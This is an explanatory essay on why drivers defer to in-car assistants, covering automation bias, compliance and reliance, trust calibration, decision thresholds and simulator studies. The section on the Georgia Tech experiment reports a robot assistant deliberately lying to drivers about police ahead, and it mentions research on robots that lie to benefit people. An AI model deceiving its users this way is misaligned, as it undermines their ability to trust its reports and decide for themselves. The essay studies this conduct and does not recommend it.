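# Why drivers follow an in-car assistant's advice against their own judgement

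## What counts as following a machine against your own judgement

Cars advise drivers through warning tones, route directions, spoken instructions and requests to take the wheel, and sometimes this advice conflicts with what the driver can see. In *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka asked students to imagine such a case. They are driving home on a city highway late in the evening when a computerised voice repeatedly warns that the engine is overheating because there is no oil pressure. The computer recommends switching the car off at once, but when they check the gauges, temperature and oil pressure are both normal.

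A driver who pulls over on the assistant's advice has followed the machine, but not necessarily against their own judgement. The driver may trust the computer more than the gauges, or may think that stopping needlessly is a less serious mistake than driving on with a fault. In a real car, unlike on a questionnaire, the driver may never have looked at the gauges. Researchers have studied all of these cases under overlapping names, so a claim that drivers defer to machines depends heavily on which one a study measured.

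### Kinds of advice, and who is driving

An in-car assistant is any system that gives the driver advice by voice, on a screen or through a robot body. A warning points to a hazard and leaves the response to the driver. An instruction names the action, such as slowing down or pulling over. Route guidance gives a series of instructions over a whole trip, which the driver can check against road signs or memory. A takeover request is a signal from an automated car that the driver must take control. Spoken comments, such as a remark that the next junction is clear, don't explicitly recommend anything but can change what a driver does.

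Collision warnings and route guidance leave drivers very different amounts of time to form their own judgement. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, set the collision warnings in their driving simulator to sound two seconds before an event began. A driver following route guidance may have a minute or more to think about the next turn. Two seconds is hardly enough to form a judgement and then overrule it, which is one reason braking at a warning is weak evidence of deference.

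It also matters who is driving, because that determines who is responsible for catching a mistake. The usual scale is *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, reprints the accompanying chart. A driver may have to act at the lowest four of the scale's six levels.

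| Level | Who is driving | What the driver must do | Example features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | The human | Drive, with warnings and momentary help | Blind spot warning, automatic emergency braking |
| 1, driver assistance | The human | Supervise constantly and step in as needed | Lane centring, or cruise control that adapts to traffic |
| 2, partial automation ("supervised automation") | The human | Supervise constantly and step in as needed | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together |
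| 3, conditional automation | The system, within set limits | Drive when the system requests it | Traffic jam chauffeur |

The SAE level of driving automation applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so it can change several times in a trip. It describes the role the driver is supposed to play, even if the driver neglects it. SAE gives the example of someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on, who still has the role of driver. Systems that only warn or inform fall outside the SAE taxonomy because they take over no part of the driving, and they can be present at any level.

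Up to Level 2, overruling bad advice is part of the driver's job. At Level 3, however, the rule for takeover requests in PAVE's chart is "When the feature requests, you must drive". A driver who takes the wheel on request, despite thinking the car is driving well, goes against their own judgement but does what the design requires.

### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the car

The main concept in this field, automation bias, comes from aviation. It is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own checking and to discount evidence against it. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots flying simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

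Following a machine against your own judgement produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when a driver follows route guidance past a sign into a closed road. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no signal, as when a driver moves into an occupied lane because the blind spot lamp did not light up.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described a simulator test in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they had five other indicators of fire to check. This was a commission error, but the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In Skitka's wording, people follow a directive either "at the expense of verifying it" against other information or "in spite of contradicting indications". Only pilots who checked the other indicators, saw no sign of fire and shut the engine down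 anyway would have acted against their own judgement, because those who never checked had no contrary judgement to override.

Current usage has the same ambiguity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", but its glossary requires only reliance "without sufficient scrutiny". The report also gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice. They overlook signs of an error, or they think the system is better than their own judgement. Only the second reason requires a person to have had a judgement of their own.

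Skitka tried to find out whether people who follow a wrong aid fail to check their instruments or check them and defer to the aid anyway. In the first study, 80 students did simulated flight-monitoring tasks, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. Those with the aid still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18. But the experiment recorded only button presses, not glances at the gauges, so we can't tell from these results whether the students failed to look or looked and deferred to the aid.

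The overheating engine scenario came from a follow-up study designed to close that gap. Sixty-nine students each made 18 choices, knowing what the computer recommended, what the gauges showed and how often each was correct (90, 80 or 50 per cent of the time). On a scale from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer, the average was −0.01. Similar scenarios about an aircraft and a nuclear plant also produced averages near zero. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mostly because they fail to check, not because they check and then discount what they find.

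That conclusion is reasonable for students answering a questionnaire with plenty of time. It applies less well in a moving car, where the driver isn't given reliability percentages and the voice is more prominent than the needle. An average near zero can also hide individuals who consistently lean one way, and in the aircraft scenario the scores did fall into two clusters, one on either side of zero.

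For half the students in the car scenario, the roles were reversed, with the gauges showing trouble and the computer showing none. Those students leaned towards the gauges. In both versions, people favoured whichever source indicated a need to stop, provided they were in a safe neighbourhood. So a driver who obeys a voice recommending a stop may be being cautious, and might have done the same for a warning light or a passenger.

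Later researchers have kept both types of error and linked them to attention. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) discussed automation bias together with complacency, which means poorly monitoring a system that seems to be working. It found complacency in experts as well as novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice did not remove it.

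### Compliance, reliance and trust

Researchers who study alarms also distinguish compliance from reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) defines compliance as the tendency to perform the action that an alert cues, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. A driver complies by braking at a collision warning, and relies on the system by skipping the glance over the shoulder because the blind spot lamp is dark. When the system is wrong, compliance leads to commission errors and reliance to omission errors.

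Compliance and reliance are linked, though unevenly. In one experiment, compliance, as measured by response times and decision thresholds, did not depend on how far people could trust the system's silence. Reliance depended on that and also on the alerts' positive predictive value, the share of them that were true. False alarms can therefore change what a driver does during quiet stretches as well as at the next alarm. People also don't fully discount bad warnings. In the 2001 experiment *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, which proposed the distinction between compliance and reliance, students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to non-valid ones until the end.

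Elsewhere, "reliance" means any dependence on a system. In research on AI advice, which uses this broader sense, "over-reliance" includes acting on a wrong recommendation.

Trust is an attitude, while compliance and reliance are behaviours. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues describe over-trust as expecting more of a system than it can deliver. Under-trust is trusting a system less than its performance warrants. Calibrated trust matches how often the system is right in the situation at hand.

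Whether people follow an aid does not directly show how much they trust it. The students in Skitka's first study estimated that about 82 per cent of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94. They underestimated its accuracy but still followed about two thirds of its wrong directives.

### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

Any piece of advice is right or wrong, and the driver follows it or does not. That gives four outcomes.

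| | Driver follows the advice | Driver rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: the driver brakes at a warning and avoids a pedestrian | Under-reliance: the driver dismisses the warning and brakes too late |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, a commission error: the driver turns into a closed road | Appropriate self-reliance: the driver sees the sign and stays on the open road |

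Following advice is not in itself over-trust, since many drivers do best when they follow good advice. In Skitka's first study, the aid created new errors, but students who had it still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

Even a single commission error does not establish over-trust. Suppose a driver's route guidance is right 99 times in 100 and the driver always follows it. The driver will take one wrong turn in 100, which is consistent with well-calibrated trust as long as nothing marked that turn as unusual. A barrier across the road would mark it as unusual and change how much trust the guidance deserves. Similarly, ignoring one true warning is weak evidence of under-trust if the system has given false alarms all week. Whether it is sensible to defer in a particular case depends on how often the driver and the assistant are each right.

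### A test for deference

The four outcomes leave out what the driver thought beforehand. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) classify each case by whether the person's first decision, the advice and the final decision were correct. When wrong advice is followed by a wrong decision, the person may have been wrong already, or may have been right and given way. The scheme also includes benign deference, in which a person who starts out wrong receives correct advice and follows it.

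To show that a driver followed a machine against their own judgement, a study needs evidence of three things:

1. The driver held a contrary judgement, or noticed that the machine was in error.
2. The advice conflicted with what the driver thought or had noticed.
3. The driver acted on the advice.

A driver can follow advice against their own judgement even when the advice is right. Most omission errors, in which a driver fails to act because the system gave no warning, do not count, because the driver usually has no contrary judgement to set aside. Under supervised automation, the nearest equivalent is a driver who sees the car drifting out of its lane and still leaves the steering to the system.

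A study that records only the final action provides evidence only for the third condition. If guidance wrongly directs 100 drivers left at a fork and 70 go left, but 55 of those were already heading left, the advice overturned at most 15 judgements. Some of those 15 drivers may have had no view about the road. A comparison group without guidance would show roughly how many drivers go left unprompted, but not whether the drivers who changed direction because of the advice had an opinion beforehand.

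Alarm studies have the same difficulty. Lees and Lee distinguish false alarms, which seem random to the driver, from "unnecessary" alarms, which sound in situations that the algorithm classes as hazardous but the driver does not. For example, a vehicle ahead pulling into a parking space might trigger one. A driver who brakes at such an alarm may not be deferring to it, because Lees and Lee decided in advance which events were harmless, and the driver may have seen the parking car as a hazard.

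Researchers usually establish a person's own judgement by asking for it before showing the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided alone, then saw the advice, then decided again. This works for a question on a screen but is awkward in a car, because researchers cannot stop traffic to record a first answer, and asking for one may prompt an opinion that the driver would not otherwise have formed. They can instead use what drivers say aloud, where they look, whether they start to turn the wheel and then stop, or an interview after the drive. All of these are weaker evidence. A glance at a road sign does not show what the driver took in, and an interview depends on memory of a moment that may have lasted two seconds.

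Some drivers change course because the advice has persuaded them, while others still think the machine is wrong and follow it anyway. Both groups meet the three conditions, and their recorded decisions look identical, so researchers can distinguish them only by asking the drivers what they believed when they acted.

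## When deferring is reasonable, and theories of why drivers go further

A driver who brakes for a collision warning they think is probably false may be acting sensibly, because braking unnecessarily usually does little harm, while failing to brake for a real hazard can kill someone. Whether to obey depends on how likely danger is once the warning has sounded, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and how reliable the driver's own view of the road is. These factors give a benchmark for reasonable deference, and further explanation is needed when drivers defer more or less than that.

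### How likely danger is when a warning sounds

Suppose a driver faces real danger in 1 of every 1,000 moments on the road. A warning system sounds in 99 per cent of the dangerous moments and 1 per cent of the safe ones. In 100,000 moments, 100 are dangerous, and 99 of those set off a warning. The other 99,900 are safe, and 999 of those set off a warning. Of the 1,098 warnings, 99 are true, so the positive predictive value is about 9 per cent.

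These figures are invented, but real systems have the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed analytically that even a sensitive system with a low false alarm rate can give mostly false warnings, because collisions are so rare. Cutting the false alarm rate in the example tenfold, to 0.1 per cent, would still leave half the warnings false. Designers can make a system wait for stronger evidence of a hazard, but as Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, later warnings leave the driver less time to respond.

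### What each mistake costs

Now suppose that a crash is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, and that braking always prevents the crash. If p is the probability of danger, the expected harm, measured in needless stops, is 100p for driving on and 1 − p for braking. Braking does less expected harm when p is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. In general the threshold is c/(c + C), where c is the harm of a needless stop and C the harm of a crash. A 9 per cent chance of danger is well above 1 per cent, so the driver should brake at every warning, although about ten in eleven are false.

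What the driver sees can lower that probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. After the warning, the odds of danger are 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10. Suppose the driver looks up and the road seems empty, and that such a view is four times as likely when the road is clear as when it is dangerous. The odds fall by a factor of four, to about 1 to 40, or a probability of 2.4 per cent. The driver should still brake, despite being more than 97 per cent sure that the warning is false. Driving on would make sense only if the view were at least ten times as likely on a clear road as on a dangerous one.

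| What the driver has to go on | Chance of danger | Best action if a crash costs 100 times a needless stop | Best action if the two cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning alone | 9% | Brake | Drive on |
| The warning, and a view 4 times likelier on a clear road | 2.4% | Brake | Drive on |
| The warning, and a view 20 times likelier on a clear road | 0.5% | Drive on | Drive on |
| The warning, and a view 4 times likelier on a dangerous road | 28% | Brake | Drive on |
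| The warning, and a view 20 times likelier on a dangerous road | 66% | Brake | Brake |

The driver who brakes at 2.4 per cent meets all three conditions for following a machine against one's own judgement, if that judgement is about the road. But the same driver may have believed all along that braking was right. An interviewer will therefore record a conflict by asking "Did you think there was a hazard?" but may not by asking "Did you think you should brake?"

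If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and the driver should ignore the warning even before looking at the road. The two mistakes are often about equally bad in route guidance, where wrongly taking a detour and wrongly refusing one may each waste ten minutes. The difference between them also shrinks when a lorry is right behind, since a needless stop could then cause a crash. A driver who has seen an apparently clear road should brake only if a crash is more than about 40 times as bad as a needless stop.

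In their framework for driver assistance, Inagaki and Itoh (2013) distinguish over-trust from over-reliance. Over-trust concerns how the driver diagnoses the situation, while over-reliance concerns which action the driver chooses, given the expected benefits and the time left to intervene. A driver can therefore obey a warning without over-trusting it, or judge its accuracy correctly and still obey too often.

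By the same benchmark, some drivers follow advice too rarely. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much later work builds on, distinguishes misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, from disuse, which is rejecting what it can do. Both terms come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. A driver who ignores every warning because most are false may be right ten times in eleven, but this is still disuse when a crash is 100 times as bad as a needless stop.

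However, few people may be able to keep braking at warnings that are nearly always false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites Sorkin and Woods's 1985 finding that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when false alarms are relatively rare. A designer who counts on drivers to follow the benchmark may therefore get less safety than calculated.

### Shared mistakes, and whether to look first

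Dividing the odds by four assumes that the driver and the machine make mistakes independently, which is only sometimes true. Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, point out that raindrops and snowflakes reflect radar waves, so a radar-based braking system may detect obstacles that are not there. Those reflections do not affect human sight, so a driver's clear view is good evidence against the warning. Liu and Hiraoka also say that glare disturbs camera-based systems, but glare can dazzle the driver too, so both may make mistakes at the same time.

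Agreement between the driver and the system is less reassuring when both tend to miss the same hazards. Suppose the system gives no warning, the road looks clear, and the driver's impression is correct 80 per cent of the time. If the two err independently, the chance of danger is about 1 in 400,000. If the driver overlooks every hazard that the system misses, it is about 1 in 80,000, five times as high. The system's silence alone would put the chance at about 1 in 99,000, so in the second case the driver's impression adds no reassurance.

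A shadow that sets off a false warning may also look like an obstacle to the driver. If most false warnings arise this way, a driver who sees an empty road during a warning has less reason than usual to think the warning is false. If the clear view halves the odds of danger instead of quartering them, the chance of danger is 4.7 per cent and the case for braking is stronger.

A driver can also look at the road before deciding, but a glance is worth the time only if it could change the decision. A glance that is right four times in five could not, because the chance of danger would be 2.4 per cent if the road looked clear and 28 per cent if it looked dangerous, and both are high enough to justify braking. A glance that is right 20 times in 21 could change the decision. Braking only when the road looked dangerous would then bring an average benefit per warning equivalent to avoiding a little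 under half a needless stop. That benefit disappears if the delay makes about one in twenty avoidable crashes unavoidable. With two seconds to respond, obeying first and looking afterwards can therefore be the better policy, quite apart from any effect of time pressure on judgement.

### Beliefs about the machine and its record

Researchers have proposed at least six reasons why people follow machines' advice further than is reasonable. Several may apply to the same driver, but each leads to a prediction that an experiment could prove wrong.

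The simplest explanation is that drivers believe the machine knows more than they do. Whether they defer also depends on how competent they think they are. In a 1994 process-control experiment by Lee and Moray, which Lee and See review, operators leaned towards manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and towards the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. In a 1997 study of a vehicle navigation aid by Kantowitz and colleagues, errors reduced trust and reliance more in a city the drivers knew than in an unfamiliar one. If the explanation is right, drivers should defer more the further their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves. It would fail if drivers who were sure they knew a junction better than the machine still took its wrong turns as often as drivers who didn't know the junction.

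In Skitka's first study, students followed most of the aid's wrong directives even though they knew their gauges were always right. A belief that the aid had better information can't explain this unless the students had stopped checking the gauges.

Misjudging who knows more can also make people trust a system too little. In a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did.

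Lee and See add that trust can be right on average and still too coarse. Trust has poor resolution when large differences in a system's capability produce only small differences in trust, and low specificity when it does not vary from one function or moment to another. For example, if route guidance is right at 98 per cent of ordinary turns but only 60 per cent of turns near roadworks, a driver who expects it to be right 97 per cent of the time everywhere may be well calibrated over a year but trust it far too much near roadworks.

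Past success is a second possible cause. Lee and See describe a loop in which people learn to trust automation mainly by using it, and monitor it less as their trust grows. They then miss some faults, so their trust keeps rising. If guidance is wrong at 5 turns in 100 and the driver notices only one of the errors, the guidance will seem 99 per cent accurate to the driver. In Lee and Moray's data, a fault reduced trust most at first, and its effect then faded exponentially. An equation of that form accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in operators' reliance (in the broad sense).

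*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model, built from simple learning units, that reproduces several laboratory findings, including the decline in monitoring and the benefit of periodically handing control back to the operator. Reproducing known results is a weaker test than predicting new ones, but it shows that learning from experience could be enough to produce the effect.

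An ideal learner would also trust a system more after it succeeded, so increased trust after success is not necessarily a bias. The effect of the order of errors is better evidence of bias. A 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis found that trust held up better when reliability began high and fell than when it began low and rose. Someone who merely counted errors would end with the same trust in both cases, or with more trust in the improving system if they gave extra weight to recent performance.

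The explanation predicts that drivers will defer little to an assistant they have never used. If they obey a new one as readily as one they have used for months, something else must be responsible. A 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray provides some evidence of this. Its operators began with high faith in automation after reading a description of what it was for.

### Effort and attention

Checking takes effort, and drivers may follow advice to avoid it. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, summarises a similar account from a 2012 conference paper by Innes-Jones, in which the operator weighs the reduced workload from monitoring less against the risk that the automation will fail. If this explanation is right, drivers should defer less when checking is easier, for instance when the road sign is in the same line of sight as the navigation arrow, and should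 stop deferring when they have the contrary evidence without any effort. Skitka's follow-up came close to that condition by telling students what both the computer and the gauges showed, and on average they favoured neither. Drivers who read the sign easily and still followed the arrow would count against this explanation.

A driver whose attention has lapsed never makes that trade. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people who had to supervise highly reliable automation along with other tasks became poor at detecting its failures. By contrast, people whose only task was monitoring caught almost all the failures in a study by Thackray and Touchstone (1989). Later experiments with experienced pilots, and with rarer faults, repeated the 1993 result. In another experiment, ten minutes of manual control substantially improved people's later detection of faults. Lapsed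 attention is the explanation that best fits what Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found about competing tasks.

If inattention is the cause, drivers who follow wrong advice should have spent little time looking at the evidence against it and should be unable to describe that evidence afterwards. Finding that they saw and understood the evidence but followed the advice anyway would rule out this explanation. It is the only one of the six in which drivers do not strictly defer, because they have no contrary judgement to give up.

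Researchers disagree about what makes attention lapse. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton describe mental workload as a balance between a task's demands and the person's resources, and argue that automation can leave a person with too little to do. This underload account implies that a modest second task could help a supervising driver, whereas the competing-tasks account implies that a second task will make the driver miss more.

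### Responsibility and authority

Drivers might also follow a machine because they feel the decision is no longer theirs. If so, telling drivers they will be held responsible for the outcome should make them defer less. They should also defer more under conditional automation, where the car has the role of driver, than under supervised automation, where the human does. If neither comparison showed a difference, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

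The most relevant experiment that Lee and See describe suggests the opposite. In 2000, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they thought was another operator but was really the same controller. People who thought others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed colleague, but no more likely to delegate to the machine. One interpretation is that people share responsibility with a colleague but keep it for themselves when working with a machine. If so, feeling responsible would make people less likely to defer to machines. A driver whose car steers itself for an hour at a time may feel differently about responsibility from someone controlling a pump.

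The sixth explanation is that drivers treat the assistant as a social authority. People respond to computers in some of the ways they respond to other people, and Lee and See note that people may attribute intentions to a machine that speaks. If this explanation is right, a firm spoken instruction should influence drivers more than an equally accurate warning light on the dashboard. If the form of the advice makes no difference, the explanation is wrong.

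Some of the evidence that people respond socially to machines does not show that they treat machines as authorities. Nass and Lee found in 2001 that software using phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to people with dominant personalities, while more tentative software appealed to submissive ones. People preferred software that resembled them, whereas obedience to authority would predict that the commanding software had the most influence on submissive users. Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2002 that people were more likely to underuse automated aids than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated aids. So even if a voice gives an assistant some human authority, the assistant may have less than a passenger would.

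The explanations do not fit compliance and reliance equally well. Obedience to authority requires a message to obey, so it can explain compliance, such as braking at a warning, but hardly reliance, such as failing to check a blind spot when the warning lamp is off. Lapsed attention explains that failure more easily. Meyer's 2001 experiment supports treating compliance and reliance separately. Lee and See report that people in the experiment were more cautious with systems that signal a hazard than with systems that signal normal operation.

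### Whether complacency is an error

Several of these explanations assume that people monitor machines less than they should. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers had not shown this. Someone with several tasks will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs, even if they divide their attention perfectly, so a missed fault does not prove poor monitoring. To establish complacency, a researcher must work out how often an ideal monitor would have looked and show that the person looked less often. Without that comparison, according to a passage that Aerossurance quotes, "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

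A simple calculation shows what such a standard might look like. Suppose each look at an instrument takes effort k, faults occur λ times an hour, and each fault does harm d for every hour it goes unnoticed, with effort and harm measured on the same scale. Someone who looks every T hours spends k/T an hour on looking. The average fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours, so late detection does λdT/2 of harm an hour. The total is lowest when T = √(2k/λd). If a system becomes four times as reliable, the ideal monitor looks half as often and notices faults later on average. Moray called monitoring that balances effort and harm "eutactic", and Lee and See offer it as an explanation, other than excessive trust, for why people miss faults.

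That formula suits a slow industrial process better than a car. If drifting out of a lane leads to a crash within three seconds, a driver who looks up once a minute will catch only about one drift in twenty, while one who looks every three seconds will catch them all. With so short a deadline, the ideal monitor either looks every three seconds or, if faults are rare and minor enough, doesn't look at all. Greater reliability does not justify an interval in between, such as ten seconds. Because a missed drift can kill, "it had always worked before" is a weak defence for a driver who was supposed to be supervising the automation.

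*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* answers Moray and Inagaki by setting a standard for dividing attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. The model rates each way of dividing attention by its efficiency, and the best way was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But these people became more efficient over time, which is the opposite of what we would expect from complacency.

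The charge of complacency is weaker when it is based on personality. In a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 per cent of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent.

In the economic model in *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011), people plan for different contingencies but can process only a limited amount of information, which makes neglecting rare events look reasonable. They are unprepared for a situation when it is improbable and calls for an action unrelated to what they normally do. Having to seize the wheel after an hour of watching the car steer meets both conditions. A third condition, that each person's best action depends on what others do, has no obvious counterpart for a lone driver. Neglect that is reasonable for the driver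 may also be unreasonable from the point of view of a pedestrian, who bears some of the risk without benefiting from the driver's rest.

People also have to be able to meet the standard. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. If so, a driver who looks away may fall short without choosing to, and the fault lies partly with a design that requires unbroken watching. Bainbridge (1983) had already warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can expand the problems with human operators when it leaves them responsible for abnormal conditions.

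The same dispute affects how researchers score people who follow advice. Liu and Hiraoka define over-trust as trusting a driving system when it cannot handle the task, so even a driver with perfectly calibrated trust over-trusts at every rare failure. They acknowledge that neither driver nor car can directly observe this at the time. Research on AI advice also tends to judge each decision by whether the advice was correct. Raees and Papangelis quote one definition of appropriate reliance as people's ability to tell correct from incorrect advice "and to act upon that discrimination".

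Taking account of how bad each mistake is can reverse the verdict that such a definition gives. Two drivers might respond differently to the 1,098 warnings. One always brakes. The other brakes only when the road looks dangerous, and reads the road correctly 80 per cent of the time. The second driver makes the right decision at about 80 per cent of the warnings and the first at only 9 per cent. But if a crash is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the first driver's mistakes are as bad as 999 needless stops and the second driver's are as bad as about 2,180. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the totals are 999 and about 220, and a driver who ignored every warning would do better still, at 99. An experiment that counts how often people follow wrong advice can't show that they followed it too often unless it also takes account of how bad each mistake would have been for them.

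## Simulator experiments in which the assistant was wrong

Researchers can safely give drivers false advice in a simulator, and they know for certain that it is false. It is harder to find out what drivers thought before hearing the advice, and in the best-known experiment of this kind, the researchers did not ask them.

### A false report of police

In 2023 Rogers, Webber and Howard of Georgia Tech published *Lying About Lying*, which describes an experiment in which 341 people online and 20 in person drove a simulated car with a robot assistant. In the scenario, they were rushing a friend to hospital, and the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, the robot falsely reported police ahead and advised them to stay under the 20 mph speed limit, saying the trip would otherwise take significantly longer.

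Nine of the 20 in-person drivers (45 per cent) did not speed. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a 2024 review of 16 studies in human-robot interaction (HRI) by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, gives the online figure as 31 per cent, and the figure for a comparison group of 100 people who had no robot as 11 per cent. The review describes the 11 per cent as the drivers who broke the limit, but this is probably a slip. If 89 per cent had kept to the limit without a robot, the robot's advice would have made people speed more.

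According to Georgia Tech's announcement of the results, drivers with the robot were 3.5 times as likely not to speed. But 31 per cent of online drivers with the robot kept to the limit, compared with 11 per cent of drivers without it, which makes them only 2.8 times as likely in the everyday sense. The announced figure is closer to the ratio of the odds, since 31 to 69 is about 3.6 times 11 to 89. The researchers also used Fisher's exact test, which statistical software often reports alongside an odds ratio. The robot's advice slowed about 20 more online drivers in every 100.

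Esposito and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the robot more, or given it more authority, in person than online. But with only 20 in-person drivers, the true in-person rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 66 per cent, which includes the online figure. The in-person drivers were also younger, with an average age of 19 compared with 36 online, and were mostly women, while the online drivers were mostly men.

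The drivers had good reasons to comply, although the announcement took the result as a sign that people trust robots too much. The advice was plausible and required them only to obey the law, and they could not check it until they had driven the road. It also served their aim of arriving quickly. Suppose the hospital is two miles away. The trip takes six minutes at 20 mph and three at 40 mph, and being stopped by the police would add ten minutes. Speeding saves three minutes but risks losing ten, so keeping to the limit is quicker on average if the chance of being stopped is above 30 per cent. These figures are invented, but a driver whose car has just detected police, and has never been wrong before, could easily put the chance higher.

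Some of the drivers who sped may have trusted the robot and believed there were police ahead, but expected the police to help once they heard about the dying friend.

The experiment clearly shows only one of the three conditions for following a machine against one's own judgement, which is that drivers acted on the advice. The comparison group suggests that most of them would otherwise have sped, so the advice probably changed some plans. But when the researchers asked in-person drivers why they had not sped, they often said that the robot knew more about the situation than they did. Those drivers appear to have changed their minds, as people do when a passenger spots a police car, rather than acted against their judgement. This fits the explanation that people defer because they think the machine has better information, and in this case the belief was reasonable. A group that heard the same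 report from a human passenger would have shown whether it mattered that a robot gave it.

*What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* (Rogers, 2024), a dissertation on robots that lie to benefit people, mainly examines how deception affects people and what happens afterwards, rather than over-trust. The drive therefore needed a lie that many people would believe, whereas a test of deference needs one that drivers have some reason to doubt.

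### Noticing a mistake and leaving the car to drive

An earlier, smaller experiment comes closer to such a test. In *Do We Blindly Trust Self-Driving Cars?* (2017), Andersen, Köslich and colleagues put 73 people in a simulated self-driving car and told them they could take control at any point. During the drive of just under two minutes, the car went through a crossing with six other cars, four of them driven by humans, then met a pedestrian, and then reached a second crossing with five other self-driving cars. The cars coordinated with one another, so the participant's car could pass through without slowing down.

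For 15 people the car was silent. The other 58 heard a synthetic voice explaining what the car was doing and why. At the second crossing, the voice announced how many self-driving cars the system had registered. Some people heard the correct number, five, while others heard two or zero. The researchers counted how many people braked, which was how they took control, and asked them afterwards whether they had noticed a mistake. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

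| Commentary at the second crossing | People | Braked | Noticed the mistake | Noticed it but did not brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | – | – |
| Correct: five cars | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Small error: two cars | 16 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Gross error: no cars | 27 | 20 | 18 | 2 |

(The paper prints 54.33 per cent for the silent car, apparently a misprint for 53.33, which is 8 out of 15.)

Over half the people in the silent car took over from a system that was handling the crossing. This looks like under-trust, and it could have been dangerous, since sudden braking in the middle of the crossing would have forced the car off its expected path, as Andersen and colleagues point out. Far fewer people braked when they heard correct commentary, though with groups of 15 the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Commentary had made no measurable difference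 at the first crossing or the pedestrian, where people could feel the car slowing down on its own.

People were about as calm when the assistant missed three of the five cars as when it counted them all. Nine of the 16 people who heard the wrong count did not notice the mistake. None of those nine braked, but they were not acting against their own judgement, because they did not know the count was wrong.

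The five people who noticed the small error and still did not brake are more interesting, because they knew the system had made a mistake about the traffic around them and left it in control. Five out of seven is 71 per cent, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 92 per cent.

It is also unclear whether all five went against their own judgement. One reason people gave for not acting on a mistake they had noticed was "It's a machine, it must know best", which is clear deference. Another was "I trust the programming more than the voice". Someone who thinks this has judged that the commentary is faulty and the driving is not, so they are following their own judgement when they leave the car alone. That judgement was sensible, since the car drove the same way whatever number the voice announced. The voice didn't recommend an action either, so the people who sat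 still were relying on the car, in the broad sense, and not complying with advice. To tell who had deferred and who had followed their own judgement, the interviewers would have needed to ask whether people thought the car was about to hit something.

Most participants were male students, and about four in five had experience with programming or robotics. People who write software may be more likely than others to see the voice and the driving as separate programs, and to think that one can fail without the other. Drivers without that background might be more alarmed by a miscount, or might defer more to the car.

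Only two of the 18 people who noticed the gross error failed to brake, compared with five of the seven who noticed the smaller one. If the size of the error made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. So people who noticed a mistake did not simply defer to the assistant. They seem to have tolerated a miscount but stepped in when the assistant failed to register any cars, which is roughly how a person with calibrated trust would behave.

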